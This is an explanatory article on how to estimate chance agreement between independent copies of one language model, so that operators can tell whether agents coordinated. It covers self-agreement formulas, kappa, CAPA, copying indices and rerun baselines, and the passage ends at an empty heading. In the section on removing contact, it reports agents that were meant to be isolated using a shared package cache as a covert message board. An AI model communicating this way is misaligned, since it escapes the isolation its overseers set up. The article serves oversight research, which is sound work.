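# Baselines for how often independent copies of one language model agree by chance

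## Why do copies of one model agree when they have no contact?

A baseline for chance agreement is an estimate of how often separate runs of one language model would give the same answer if no information passed between them. Such runs are common. Thousands of people ask one model questions at the same time, a developer asks it the same question thirty times and keeps the most common answer, and an operator assigns a shared task to a group of agents that all run on one model. Each run is an instance, or copy, with its own context (the text available to the model) and its own random draws.

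Instances of one model often give the same answer, possibly because the same program tends to respond to the same question in the same way. An operator who notices this in a group of agents may suspect that they have exchanged messages or settled on a plan, which is also possible.

### How a model draws an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes how it generates text. A neural network takes the prompt and whatever the model has written so far, and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A separate routine, the sampler, draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The program adds the token to the text and repeats these steps until the sampler draws a token that marks the end. This repeated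 drawing is called sampling. A setting called temperature makes the probabilities more or less even before each draw, and at temperature zero the sampler always takes the most likely token.

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. The probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that end in that answer. In some of the experiments in *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026), the model had to reply with only one letter, so the sum has a single term. When a model writes out its reasoning first, too many different texts can end in the same letter to add them all up, but we can estimate the answer probabilities by running the model many times and counting the answers. In both cases, the weights (the numbers that the model acquired in training), the context and the sampling settings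 determine the probabilities.

Two copies with the same weights and the same prompt assign the same probabilities to possible responses, but the sampler draws each copy's response separately. Corvelo Benz and colleagues imagine an evaluator who compares two models on a benchmark without knowing that they are identical. On some questions one copy will be right and the other wrong, and the evaluator may need many responses to conclude that the two are equally accurate.

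On real servers, copies given the same prompt can compute slightly different probabilities. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 runs of a large Qwen model at temperature zero on the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The number of requests a server handles at once changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This changes the rounding, which can change the token chosen when two are almost equally probable. With software that keeps the order of addition fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical.

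The Feynman texts also show why an agreement rate, the probability that two instances give the same answer, needs a stated rule for what counts as the same. The most common text occurred 78 times, so two runs picked at random match word for word less than 8% of the time. If only the wording of the birthplace has to match, two runs agree about 98% of the time.

### The null model and the self-agreement rate

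A null model is a stated account of how the data would arise if the dependence in question were absent. For copies of one model the basic version is short: given the context, each instance draws its answer independently of the others. If p(a) is the probability of answer a in that context, then

P(copy 1 answers a and copy 2 answers b) = p(a) × p(b),

and for a larger group the joint probability is the product of all the separate ones. Dependence means that this product fails, so that knowing one copy's answer changes the probabilities for another's, even after one has taken into account everything that the null model holds fixed.

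Two copies agree if both answer a, or both answer b, and so on through the list. These cases exclude one another, so their probabilities add. The self-agreement rate, the agreement rate of two isolated instances in the same context, is therefore the sum of the squared answer probabilities:

self-agreement = p(a)² + p(b)² + p(c)² + …

A model might answer a question with A, B or C, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If two copies answer independently, the probability of each combination of answers is the product of the individual probabilities.

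| | Copy 2: A (0.7) | Copy 2: B (0.2) | Copy 2: C (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1: A (0.7) | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Copy 1: B (0.2) | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Copy 1: C (0.1) | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

If a model gives three answers with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, two copies with no contact agree 54% of the time, because 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54. If they guessed uniformly among the three answers, they would agree 33% of the time. The difference comes entirely from the uneven probabilities. With k possible answers, the agreement rate equals 1/k plus the sum of the squared distances between each probability and 1/k, so it is lowest for uniform guessing and reaches 100% when the model always gives the same answer. Codebreakers have used the same sum of squared probabilities since the 1920s. Two unrelated English texts laid side by side match on about 6.7% of their letters, compared with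 3.8% for random letters, because both use E far more than Q.

The relative gap widens in larger groups. In the three-answer example, five isolated copies all agree 17% of the time, while five uniform guessers would all agree about 1% of the time.

Measured rates are often higher still. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition of self-agreement, which is how often two separate replies from one model match. It put 12 open requests, such as naming a city or a colour, to 16 models, 50 times each, with no shared context or memory between queries. Self-agreement averaged 58% and ranged from 27% to 92% across models, while pairs of human participants agreed 14% of the time. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports five independent queries for each of some 750 scenarios in strategic games. All five runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose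 the same action in 92.7% of scenarios, and all five runs of the much smaller Qwen3-30B did so in 22.2%. An observer might well mistake agreement as frequent as Claude Sonnet 4.5's for coordination, even though the queries were independent.

Foster's experiments show that agreement depends on the probability distribution from which the copies' choices are drawn. In his game, one player gains by matching the opponent's choice. In equilibrium, that player should pick each of two actions half the time, so two copies that did so would agree in 50% of cases. Across six models and three versions of the game, copies that reasoned before answering agreed in 90% to 100% of cases, with one exception at 57%. When Foster offered the models a random-number tool, still with no contact between copies, agreement fell to between 48% and 53% for three of the six.

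### Shared distribution, shared cause and contact

Two instances of a model can agree because they sample from the same distribution, because something outside the model influences both, or because they have contact, meaning any path by which one instance's output can reach the other.

The shared distribution produces agreement without dependence. In the three-answer example, learning that copy 1 answered A leaves the probability that copy 2 will answer A at 0.7. For an observer who does not know the probabilities, however, copy 1's answer is evidence that the model tends to answer A. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that an observer could typically predict one instance's responses to some extent from another's, even when the two had followed different lines of reasoning. The observer learns about the model from the first instance's responses, but this does not imply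 a link between the two runs.

A shared cause can make copies agree even when they have no contact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) describes Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two events are positively correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause, and given that cause they are independent. For copies of a model, the common cause may be a hint in the context, an error message that a testing program returned to all of them, or a random seed, the number that starts the sampler's sequence of draws.

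Suppose a model answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, averaged over two equally likely hints. The probabilities are 0.95, 0.05 and 0 after the first hint, and 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 after the second. Two copies whose hints are drawn separately agree 54% of the time. Two copies that receive the same hint agree 90.5% of the time if it is the first and 36.5% if it is the second, an average of 63.5%. The extra 9.5 percentage points equal the sum of the variances of the three probabilities across hints. This increase comes from the shared hint, without any message between the copies, and the product rule still holds for each hint taken separately.

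Text that the model itself has written can serve as the hint. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, separate queries that continued from the same sampled reasoning produced more similar probability estimates than queries that shared only the original prompt.

Ignoring the context can also make independent copies look dependent. In one version of Foster's game, the model Gemma 4 chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. Foster had listed each action first in half of the prompts, so each action made up exactly half of the pooled replies. Squaring those two shares and adding them gives a predicted agreement of 50%, but two copies with the same prompt agreed every time.

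Copies agree most when they share a random seed. Corvelo Benz and colleagues point out that giving several models the same random numbers changes how their outputs pair up, but not the probabilities of each model's outputs. Identical copies with identical prompts and a shared seed therefore agree 100% of the time, leaving aside the rounding effects of a busy server. Each copy still answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so inspecting one copy's answers would not reveal the shared seed.

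Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, had models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters each answer a whole benchmark many times, and checked whether some questions tended to be right or wrong together on the same passes. In 12 runs where every answer had its own seed, Ali found no pattern beyond what independent draws would produce. A clear pattern did appear in one run where all the questions in a pass shared a seed, and in two runs where they shared a set of worked examples in the prompt. These results support the assumption of independent draws but do not prove it, because Ali compared answers to different questions rather than two copies' answers to one question, and in simulations the test usually missed a link confined to nine questions.

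Contact between copies can raise the agreement rate as much as a shared cause does. If copy 2 reads copy 1's answer, repeats it 20% of the time and otherwise answers independently, the two agree in 20% + 80% × 54% = 63.2% of cases, almost exactly the rate with the shared hint. Contact can also lower the rate, since copies that divide a task between them may agree less often than isolated ones would.

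### What a baseline should absorb

The baseline is the agreement that a null model predicts, and excess agreement is the observed agreement minus the baseline. For copies of one model, the baseline has to account for their shared distribution. It should also account for every other known shared cause that the investigator does not want to count as evidence. For example, if all the agents received the same error message, the isolated copies used for comparison must receive it too. The baseline must not include agreement caused by contact. Choosing which causes to hold fixed means choosing a null model, and the effect of any cause the investigator overlooks, such as a shared seed, will be counted in the excess.

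Suppose that pairs of agents agree 60% of the time on the three-answer question. That is 27 points above the rate for uniform guessing, which looks like coordination, but only 6 points above the self-agreement rate of 54%, which could be luck if there were few runs. If the model's probabilities were instead 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, isolated copies would agree 81.5% of the time, and agents that agreed 60% of the time would be disagreeing more often than expected by chance. Interpreting the 60% figure therefore requires knowing the model's answer probabilities.

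A positive excess means little unless we know what its baseline left out. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) measures excess agreement for models and human readers on a single scale. GPT-5.4 scored +0.272 against itself on a fresh call with the same prompt. The two calls had no contact, so the baseline evidently did not account for the model's own preferences. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, which come from rival companies, scored +0.203 with each other, about twice what GPT-4o scored with itself.

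Instructions also change the baseline. When Ballestero and colleagues told models that they would earn a reward for matching another model's answer, average self-agreement rose from 58% to 72%, even though the models had no contact. They shifted towards focal answers, the ones that stand out. Promising a reward for differing lowered self-agreement to 27%. The baseline for agents told to coordinate should therefore come from isolated copies given the same instructions.

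Wrong consensus is the clearest test of how much agreement the shared distribution can explain, because many copies making the same mistake look particularly suspicious. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) took batches of repeated samples in which the most common answer was wrong. They estimated the model's preferences on each question from other batches and simulated independent draws from those preferences. For five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced practically all of the observed agreement on both a multiple-choice science test and a set of open-answer mathematics problems. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81% to 93% on the science test and 59% to 78% on the mathematics problems. Spreading the wrong answers evenly over the wrong options reproduced only 34% to 55%. Zhang and colleagues collected the open-weight samples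 under one protocol but took the GPT-4.1 data from a public source, so the difference between the models may come from how the samples were collected. On the mathematics problems, a null model that lets preferences vary from batch to batch more than accounts for the GPT-4.1 agreement that fixed preferences leave unexplained, so that remainder is not evidence of contact.

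## Which baseline should observed agreement be compared with?

Excess agreement depends on the baseline as well as the data, as the results of Zhang and colleagues illustrate. Researchers have used at least five baselines. The weakest is the agreement expected if copies guessed uniformly among the options. Stricter baselines account for the copies' overall answer frequencies, their accuracy, or the answers other models give to the same question. The strictest comes from rerunning the same model in the same context.

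Many studies divide the excess by the largest excess possible, which gives a chance-corrected score:

score = (observed agreement − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The score is 0 when agreement equals the baseline, 1 when the copies always agree, and negative when agreement is below the baseline.

### Uniform guessing

Two copies that guess uniformly among k options agree with probability 1/k. Many studies look only at questions that both models got wrong, because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right. Excluding the correct answer leaves k − 1 options, so the baseline becomes 1/(k − 1). This baseline accounts only for the number of options, so any tendency to favour one option over another counts as dependence.

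*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applied this baseline to multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's (349 models, 12,032 questions) and Stanford's Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions). Every Helm question has three wrong options, so the baseline there is 1/3. The Hugging Face questions have between three and ten options, and averaging 1/(k − 1) over them, where k is the number of options, gives 0.127. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time on Hugging Face and about 60% of the time on Helm. Corrected for chance, these scores are about 0.34 and 0.40. All of the Hugging Face pairs and 97.5% of the Helm pairs exceeded the baseline.

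Kim and colleagues then used a regression to examine what accounted for the excess. On the Hugging Face data, a shared developer was associated with 6.6 points more agreement on errors, and a shared architecture with 7.6 points more. Pairs of accurate models also agreed more than pairs of weak ones, even after controlling for these links. In the Helm data, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, differing on about four of some 3,100. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. Two copies of one model could agree this often without any contact, but comparing the figure with a uniform baseline can't show whether that is what happened.

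Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, applied the same baseline to 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of over 12,000 questions with up to ten options each. For each pair of models, he reported a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which agreement exceeded the prediction. The lowest was 2.97 and the median was 13.15. These scores are high partly because the test is large. In the median pair, both models got about 4,600 of the same questions wrong, and with that many ten-option questions, an excess of only 6 percentage points gives a z-score of 13.

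Some of the agreement that Bradley found was due to the test itself. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same answer and were marked wrong, but on six of the seven the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Models' preferences can also be extreme. Bradley asked GPT-4o nine three-option questions 1,200 times each, with the options in random order and without the passage the questions were based on. On three of them, GPT-4o gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. Two isolated copies would agree on those questions at least 98% of the time, compared with 33% if they guessed uniformly. Agreement above a uniform baseline therefore shows only that the models were not guessing at random.

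### Overall answer frequencies

A model may choose option A more often than option B whatever the question. To allow for this, an investigator can count how often each answer occurs over all the questions together. If q₁(a) and q₂(a) are the shares of answer a among the replies of copies 1 and 2, the pooled baseline is

q₁(a) × q₂(a) + q₁(b) × q₂(b) + q₁(c) × q₂(c) + …

The chance-corrected score with this baseline is Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 to measure how well two people agree when they sort the same items into categories. A similar score, Scott's pi, averages the two sets of shares before squaring them. For copies of one model, the two scores differ only by sampling error.

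The pooled baseline holds each copy's general answer habits fixed, but not the question. As a result, it makes independent copies look dependent. Let p(a|q) be the probability that the model gives answer a to question q, and let m(a) be the average of that probability over all questions. Two isolated copies agree on question q with probability

p(a|q)² + p(b|q)² + p(c|q)² + …

Mean self-agreement is the average of this sum over the questions, so each answer contributes the mean of its squared probabilities. The pooled baseline averages first and squares afterwards, so each answer contributes m(a)², the square of its mean probability. For a single answer, the gap between the two is

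(mean of p(a|q)² over questions) − m(a)²

The mean of the squares minus the square of the mean is the variance. Adding up the answers gives

mean self-agreement − pooled baseline = the sum, over answers, of the variance of p(a|q) across questions

A variance is never negative, so the pooled baseline cannot exceed the mean self-agreement of isolated copies. The two are equal only if the model answers every question with the same probabilities. The question is a shared cause of both copies' answers, just as a hint given to both would be. For two different models, covariances replace the variances, and pooling inflates apparent dependence whenever both models tend to favour the same answers on the same questions.

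Suppose a model chooses between A and B with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) on one question and (0.1, 0.9) on another. On either question, independent copies agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Over both questions, A and B each make up half of the replies, so the pooled baseline is 0.5² + 0.5² = 50%. The 32-point gap is the sum of the variances of the two answers' probabilities across questions. Each probability is 0.4 from its mean of 0.5 on both questions, so each variance is 0.16. The chance-corrected score is (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64, even though the copies answered separately. Collecting more replies would not remove the gap, because it is not a sampling error.

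The score depends on the order in which the test lists its options. If the test swaps the second question's two options and the model still prefers the same content, both questions have probabilities (0.9, 0.1), so the pooled baseline rises to 82% and the score falls to zero. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) rejects Cohen's kappa for multiple-choice tests because anyone can reorder the options, which means the letters are not categories with meaningful frequencies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) calculates a pooled baseline only as a negative control, because that baseline does not depend on the question.

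### Frequencies adjusted for accuracy

"Correct" means the same thing on every question, unlike the letter A. Goel and colleagues build on error consistency, a measure that Geirhos and colleagues published in 2020 for comparing image classifiers with people. It counts two models as matching when both are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. Independent models with accuracies c₁ and c₂ match with probability c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂). Two independent models that are each 90% accurate would match on 82% of questions.

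Error consistency treats any two wrong answers as a match, so two models that are always wrong in different ways get a perfect score. Goel and colleagues designed their own measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), to avoid this. For each question they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option, add up the products, and average the result over questions. This is how often the models would agree if one kept sampling answers from both. The baseline is

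c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂) × (average of 1/(k − 1) over questions)

where c₁ and c₂ are now the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The first term is the chance that both are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and happen to choose the same wrong option, if each spreads its errors evenly. CAPA is the chance-corrected score that results.

This baseline holds the models' accuracies and the number of options fixed. Models with no link between them can still agree more often than this baseline, because some questions are harder than others and some wrong options are more tempting than others. In the two-question case above, if the model's favourite answer is right on both questions, the average probability of a correct answer is 0.9, the baseline is 82% and the score is zero. If A is the right answer to both questions, the average is 0.5, the baseline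 drops to 50% and the score is 0.64 again, although the copies' behaviour is unchanged.

Goel and colleagues computed CAPA for 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group, so that similarity between a model and its direct descendants would not distort the result. On MMLU-Pro and a second collection of hard tasks, more accurate models had higher CAPA scores. Question difficulty did not seem to explain the trend, because similarity rose only slightly on harder questions. In a separate experiment, nine models judged free-text answers written by other models. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them on CAPA, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for the judged model's accuracy.

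Software engineers met the problem of varying difficulty forty years earlier. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the system takes the majority output, in the hope that independent programs will fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, gave a mathematical account of why they may not. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes their key idea as the recognition that the inputs to a program vary in difficulty. Suppose that a fraction t(x) of all the versions that programmers might write would fail on input x. Two versions written separately both fail on x with probability t(x)², and averaging over inputs gives

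probability of joint failure = (mean of t)² + variance of t

The pooling identity also applies here, with failure in place of a particular answer. Suppose one input in a hundred makes half of all versions fail, and the rest cause no failures. Each version then fails on 0.5% of inputs. Multiplying two versions' failure rates gives a joint failure rate of 0.0025%, but the true rate is 0.25%, a hundred times higher. Eckhardt and Lee called the function behind this effect the intensity of coincident errors.

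In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether 27 independently prepared versions of one program failed independently. Each version went through a million tests, and Knight and Leveson rejected a model based on independent failures at the 99% confidence level, according to a passage that Ganssle quotes in a blog post. Proponents of multiversion programming objected. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* describes the hypothesis tested as the statistical independence of version failures. Rejecting it did not imply that the programmers had copied from one another, since hard inputs alone can make versions fail together.

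### Question-specific frequencies from other models

Holding difficulty and tempting wrong answers fixed requires separate probabilities for each question. Examiners who suspect that one candidate copied from another have long estimated these from the answers of candidates in general. A widely used statistic is omega, which James Wollack introduced in 1997. It takes the number of matching answers, subtracts the number expected without copying, and divides by the standard error:

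omega = (observed matches − expected matches) / standard error

The expected number of matching answers is the sum, over questions, of the probability that a candidate of the suspect's ability would choose the option that the other candidate chose. Wollack adapted a 1977 index by Frary, Tideman and Watts, according to *Wollack 1997 Omega Collusion Index*, a page by ASC, which sells test-analysis software. He replaced the index's rough probability estimates with ones from item response theory, which models how the chance of each answer changes with ability.

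Later methods refine the same comparison. *Detecting Answer Copying* gives the exact distribution of the number of chance matches when the answer probabilities are known, and the distribution expected if one candidate copied. Zopluoglu (2019) describes the M4 index, which models the numbers of matching right answers and matching wrong answers jointly instead of adding them. Keeping the two counts separate matters because two good candidates will share many right answers whether or not they cheat.

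Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, apply this approach to 18 language models from six families. They use two null models, one for whether a pair of language models fail together and another for whether the pair choose the same wrong option.

For joint failure, Kuai and colleagues measure a question's difficulty by the share of the other 16 models that got it wrong. Leaving out the pair under test keeps its own answers from influencing its baseline. They then fit a curve for each model that converts difficulty into a probability of failure. Under the null model, the two models fail independently on questions of equal difficulty, so the probability that both fail is the product of their failure probabilities. Kuai and colleagues give more weight to excess joint failures on easy questions, because two models that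 both miss a question most others get right are more likely to share a blind spot.

They use the other models' wrong answers to estimate the probability that a failing model picks each wrong option. If these probabilities are π₁, π₂ and so on, two failing models that choose independently pick the same wrong option with probability π₁² + π₂² + … . This is the self-agreement formula with probabilities estimated from other models in place of the model's own.

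On 1,000 biology and psychology questions from MMLU-Pro, the strongest link by both measures was between Llama-3-70B and its successor Llama-3.1-70B. Some pairs of models from rival companies also chose the same wrong option more often than the null model predicts, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet with GPT-5. These results remained significant after a correction for testing many pairs. Kuai and colleagues stress that they found an association in behaviour but did not establish its cause.

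The adjustment was useful for identifying where model judges were less reliable. When three of the models judged answers to other questions, their approval was less reliable for some models than for others. This drop in reliability had a correlation of 0.52 with the adjusted measure of shared wrong options. Its correlation with the raw rate of shared wrong answers was −0.11, which was not statistically significant.

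However, the estimates are weak on easy questions because few other models get them wrong. Kuai and colleagues add one imaginary vote to each wrong option so that none has a probability of zero. If four other models miss a ten-option question and all choose the same wrong answer, the estimated chance of a match is about 20%. This is much closer to the 11% for uniform guessing than to the near-certainty that four identical choices would suggest, so the baseline on such questions is only slightly stricter than a uniform one.

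They also collected answers at temperature zero wherever a model allowed it. Their null model therefore treats failure as random across questions rather than across runs. Two copies of one model tested this way would miss almost exactly the same questions, so their failures would look extremely dependent.

Tieman and Markou retain the randomness between runs. They took five samples per question from each of 38 models on ten families of benchmarks and compared every sample of one model with every sample of the other, up to 25 comparisons per question. Among the comparisons in which at least one model was wrong, they counted those in which both gave the same wrong answer. Their baseline is

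e₁e₂ / (e₁ + e₂ − e₁e₂) × h

where e₁ and e₂ are the two models' error rates. The fraction is the chance that both are wrong, given that at least one is. The factor h is the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match, estimated from the other 36 models and averaged over questions.

They used the resulting scores to test whether models that write differently also fail differently. Average scores fell from 0.167 for the pairs whose text was most alike in sequential structure to 0.086 for the least alike, so even the latter stayed above the baseline. Part of this excess may come from pooling. The factor h accounts for each question's tempting wrong answers, but the error rates are averages over all questions. Suppose that two independent models each err 10% of the time on the easy half of a test and 50% of the time on the hard half, and that their answers match half the time when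 both are wrong. The baseline predicts a shared wrong answer in 8.8% of the relevant comparisons, but the true rate is 13.8%, so the models would score 0.05 despite being independent. Tieman and Markou point out that their measure does not separate failing on the same question from choosing the same wrong answer.

They also computed CAPA for the same models on the eight benchmarks with fixed options. The two measures ranked the pairs of models in much the same order, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.98. A rough baseline may therefore be enough to find which pairs are most alike, but testing whether a particular pair agrees more than expected by chance requires a more accurate one, because the result depends on how much agreement the baseline attributes to chance.

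A baseline from other models accounts for whatever affects models in general, including mistakes in the answer key like those Bradley found. The excess over this baseline reflects anything the pair shares and the comparison models lack, such as training data, a common ancestor or contact. If the comparison models include close relatives of the pair, the family's shared tendencies raise the baseline and reduce the excess.

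### Reruns of the same model

The rerun baseline uses repeated runs of the model itself instead of other models. An investigator runs the model many times in isolation on each question to estimate the answer probabilities p(a|q). The baseline is the mean self-agreement from the pooling derivation, which is the sum of the squared probabilities for each question, averaged over the questions.

Observed agreement can be compared with how often independent reruns of the model would agree. If both copies had the same context, this baseline is the sum of the squared probabilities of each answer. If their contexts differed, each square is replaced by the product of that answer's probabilities in the two contexts. The baseline holds fixed the weights, the prompt and the sampling settings, and therefore every preference the model brings to the question. Any agreement above it then comes only from influences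 that link particular runs, such as a message, a shared file, a common random seed, or a hint that the original copies received and the reruns did not. The reruns should use the context that the copies had before any contact, since reruns that include another copy's message would reproduce its effect.

An invented example shows how far the five baselines can differ. A model answers four questions with three options each. On every question it gives its favourite answer 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Its favourites are A, A, B and C, and the first three are correct. Other models, taken together, give the same favourites 70% of the time and the other two options 20% and 10% of the time. Isolated copies of the model agree 66% of the time by chance, so any agreement score above zero is spurious.

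| Baseline | What it holds fixed | Predicted agreement | Score for isolated copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | Number of options | 33% | 0.49 |
| Overall answer frequencies | General preference for A, B or C | 35% | 0.47 |
| Adjusted for accuracy | Average accuracy, number of options | 46% | 0.37 |
| Other models | Each answer's appeal to models in general | 54% | 0.26 |
| Reruns | The model's own answer probabilities | 66% | 0 |

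The predictions do not always rise in this order. When all questions have the same number of options, the uniform, pooled and accuracy-adjusted baselines can never exceed the self-agreement of isolated copies, so any error makes them too low. A baseline from other models can be too low or too high. Suppose other models choose A 95% of the time on a two-option question, while the model under study is undecided between A and B. The baseline is then 90.5% agreement, but isolated copies agree only 50% of the time. If one copy read the other's answer and repeated it in 60% of cases, agreement would rise to 80%, which is still below the baseline, so the comparison would not reveal the contact.

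### Matching the baseline to the question

The main choice is between a baseline of other models and one of reruns of the same model, and it depends on whether the comparison is meant to detect shared training or discount it. Someone who wants to know whether two models have a common origin can look for agreement above the level found between other models. Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B, for example, score highly on Kuai and colleagues' measures because they share habits that most models lack. Someone who suspects that two copies of Llama-3-70B exchanged messages has to discount those habits, since copies share all of their training and would agree far more than other models do even without any contact. A baseline of reruns accounts for the agreement that comes from shared training.

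Reruns are the wrong baseline for judging whether an extra copy adds a safeguard. Suppose a company asks three copies of one model to check a calculation and accepts the majority view. The copies would agree no more often than a rerun baseline predicts, which correctly indicates that they drew their answers independently, but they can still be prone to the same mistake. On the fourth question in the invented example, a single copy gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time, and voting among three copies raises that to 89.6%. The company needs a baseline against which shared errors show up as excess agreement, such as one adjusted for accuracy or taken from other models.

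For an observer who knows the model's answer probabilities, only the rerun baseline measures dependence between runs, and the other baselines merely detect bias in the model. For anyone else, the other baselines also measure dependence, because one copy's error is evidence that the next copy will err too. That is the kind of dependence that matters for catching errors, which is why Kuai and colleagues and Tieman and Markou study it.

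An investigator who uses reruns as the baseline still has to decide which parts of the context to keep the same. In the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, promising a reward for matching raised self-agreement by 14 points. Reruns that include the promise build those points into the baseline, which suits a search for messages between agents. To measure how well agents coordinate without messages, the investigator would leave the promise out of the reruns, so that the 14 points count as agreement above the baseline.

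Examiners have less choice, because they cannot have a candidate sit the same exam a hundred times with no memory of the earlier attempts. Omega's baseline therefore has to come from other candidates, and two students who learned the same mistake from the same teacher may look like copiers. Someone investigating a language model is in a similar position if the developer has withdrawn it and only the logs remain. Other models can then supply a baseline, but part of any agreement above that baseline will reflect the withdrawn model's own preferences, and the investigator may be unable to tell how much.

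Where both baselines are available, the gap between them measures how much agreement comes from the model's own preferences. If copies of the model in the invented example agreed 75% of the time, they would exceed the other models' baseline by 21 points. The model's own preferences would account for 12 of those points, and the remaining 9 would need another explanation. The chance-corrected score would be 0.46 against the other models and 0.26 against the reruns.

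## How is a baseline built by rerunning the model in isolation?

The worked examples so far took the model's answer probabilities as known. For a real model, an investigator has to estimate them from isolated reruns, which are fresh runs of the same model in the same context with every path of contact removed. Suppose that two coding agents on one project both chose the same database, and their operator wants to know how often two copies would do so without exchanging anything. The operator can estimate this as follows:

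1. Save the context that each agent had before any contact, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the task, the tool descriptions and any files the agent could open.
2. Match the model version, the tools and the decoding settings, such as temperature and the limit on output length.
3. Remove every path of contact.
4. Run the model many times from the saved context, with fresh random draws each time.
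5. Sort the answers by the rule for sameness that applied to the original agents.
6. Compute the same statistic for the reruns as for the original agents.

### Matching the original conditions

Settings that look incidental can change what a model does. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) ran groups of four copies of one model with a shared workspace, where each copy could save short notes and read what was there. When the prompt told copies of GPT-6 Astra to check the workspace again before submitting an answer, they read one another's notes in all 50 groups. Without that instruction, they did so in 1 of 50. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol and got the same figures.

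Technical settings also affected the results. For GPT-5.4-mini, 17 sets of tasks gave usable data at two levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies. The copies read one another's notes in 12 of the 17 sets at the level "none" and in 5 at "low". Abrahamsson and colleagues also sent 50 identical requests to GPT-5.4-mini by two routes. Through OpenAI's own interface, every reply contained a single command, as the prompt required. Through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to model providers, 7 of the 50 replies contained several commands. Reruns should therefore use the original prompt word for word, with the same route and settings.

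Discarding unreadable replies can bias the result. The second researcher's program rejected replies with several commands and dropped any agent that sent two unreadable replies in a row. In one condition, 87 of 173 rejected replies began with a command to write a note, so the rule removed many agents that were about to save notes that other agents could have read. An investigator who discards replies should apply the same rule to the original agents and the reruns, and report how many replies were discarded from each group.

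Even one-word answers need a careful rule for when two count as the same. Ballestero and colleagues removed accents and capitals, corrected spelling by hand, and had GPT-5 merge plurals, acronyms and alternative names. If an operator applied these steps to the original agents' answers but compared the reruns word for word, the baseline would be too low and the difference would look like coordination.

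### Removing contact

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) defines isolation by what each call to the model can read. A thread is a sequence of calls in which each call reads only the task and that thread's own earlier outputs. A set of runs is non-communicating if no call reads another thread's output and a fixed rule, such as a majority vote, combines the answers. This definition also excludes runs that read each other's output through a shared resource that nobody intended for messages. Abrahamsson and colleagues describe a case from July 2026 in which OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated used a shared cache of software packages as a message board.

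Removing a message may also remove other things, such as an extra turn in which to reconsider. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Accuracy*, controlled for this. They had three copies of a model answer each question alone, saved the answers, and then asked each copy to review its own answer, either with or without a message from another copy. On a medical exam, they looked at pairs of Qwen3-4B copies in which one was initially wrong and the other right. After reading the other's full reasoning, the wrong copy switched to the right answer 80.2% of the time. Without a message, it switched 6.9% of the time on the exam and 14.0% of the time on a set of hard science questions. A baseline taken from the first answers alone would count the switches that happen without a message as an effect of contact.

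A message also makes the context longer, which could affect the answer whatever the message contains. *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026) tests for this with a control that replaces the other agents' consensus with irrelevant Wikipedia text. It also includes runs that disable the message and keep every other parameter the same. Together, the two controls can separate the effect of extra text from the effect of what other agents wrote.

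### Estimating the agreement rate

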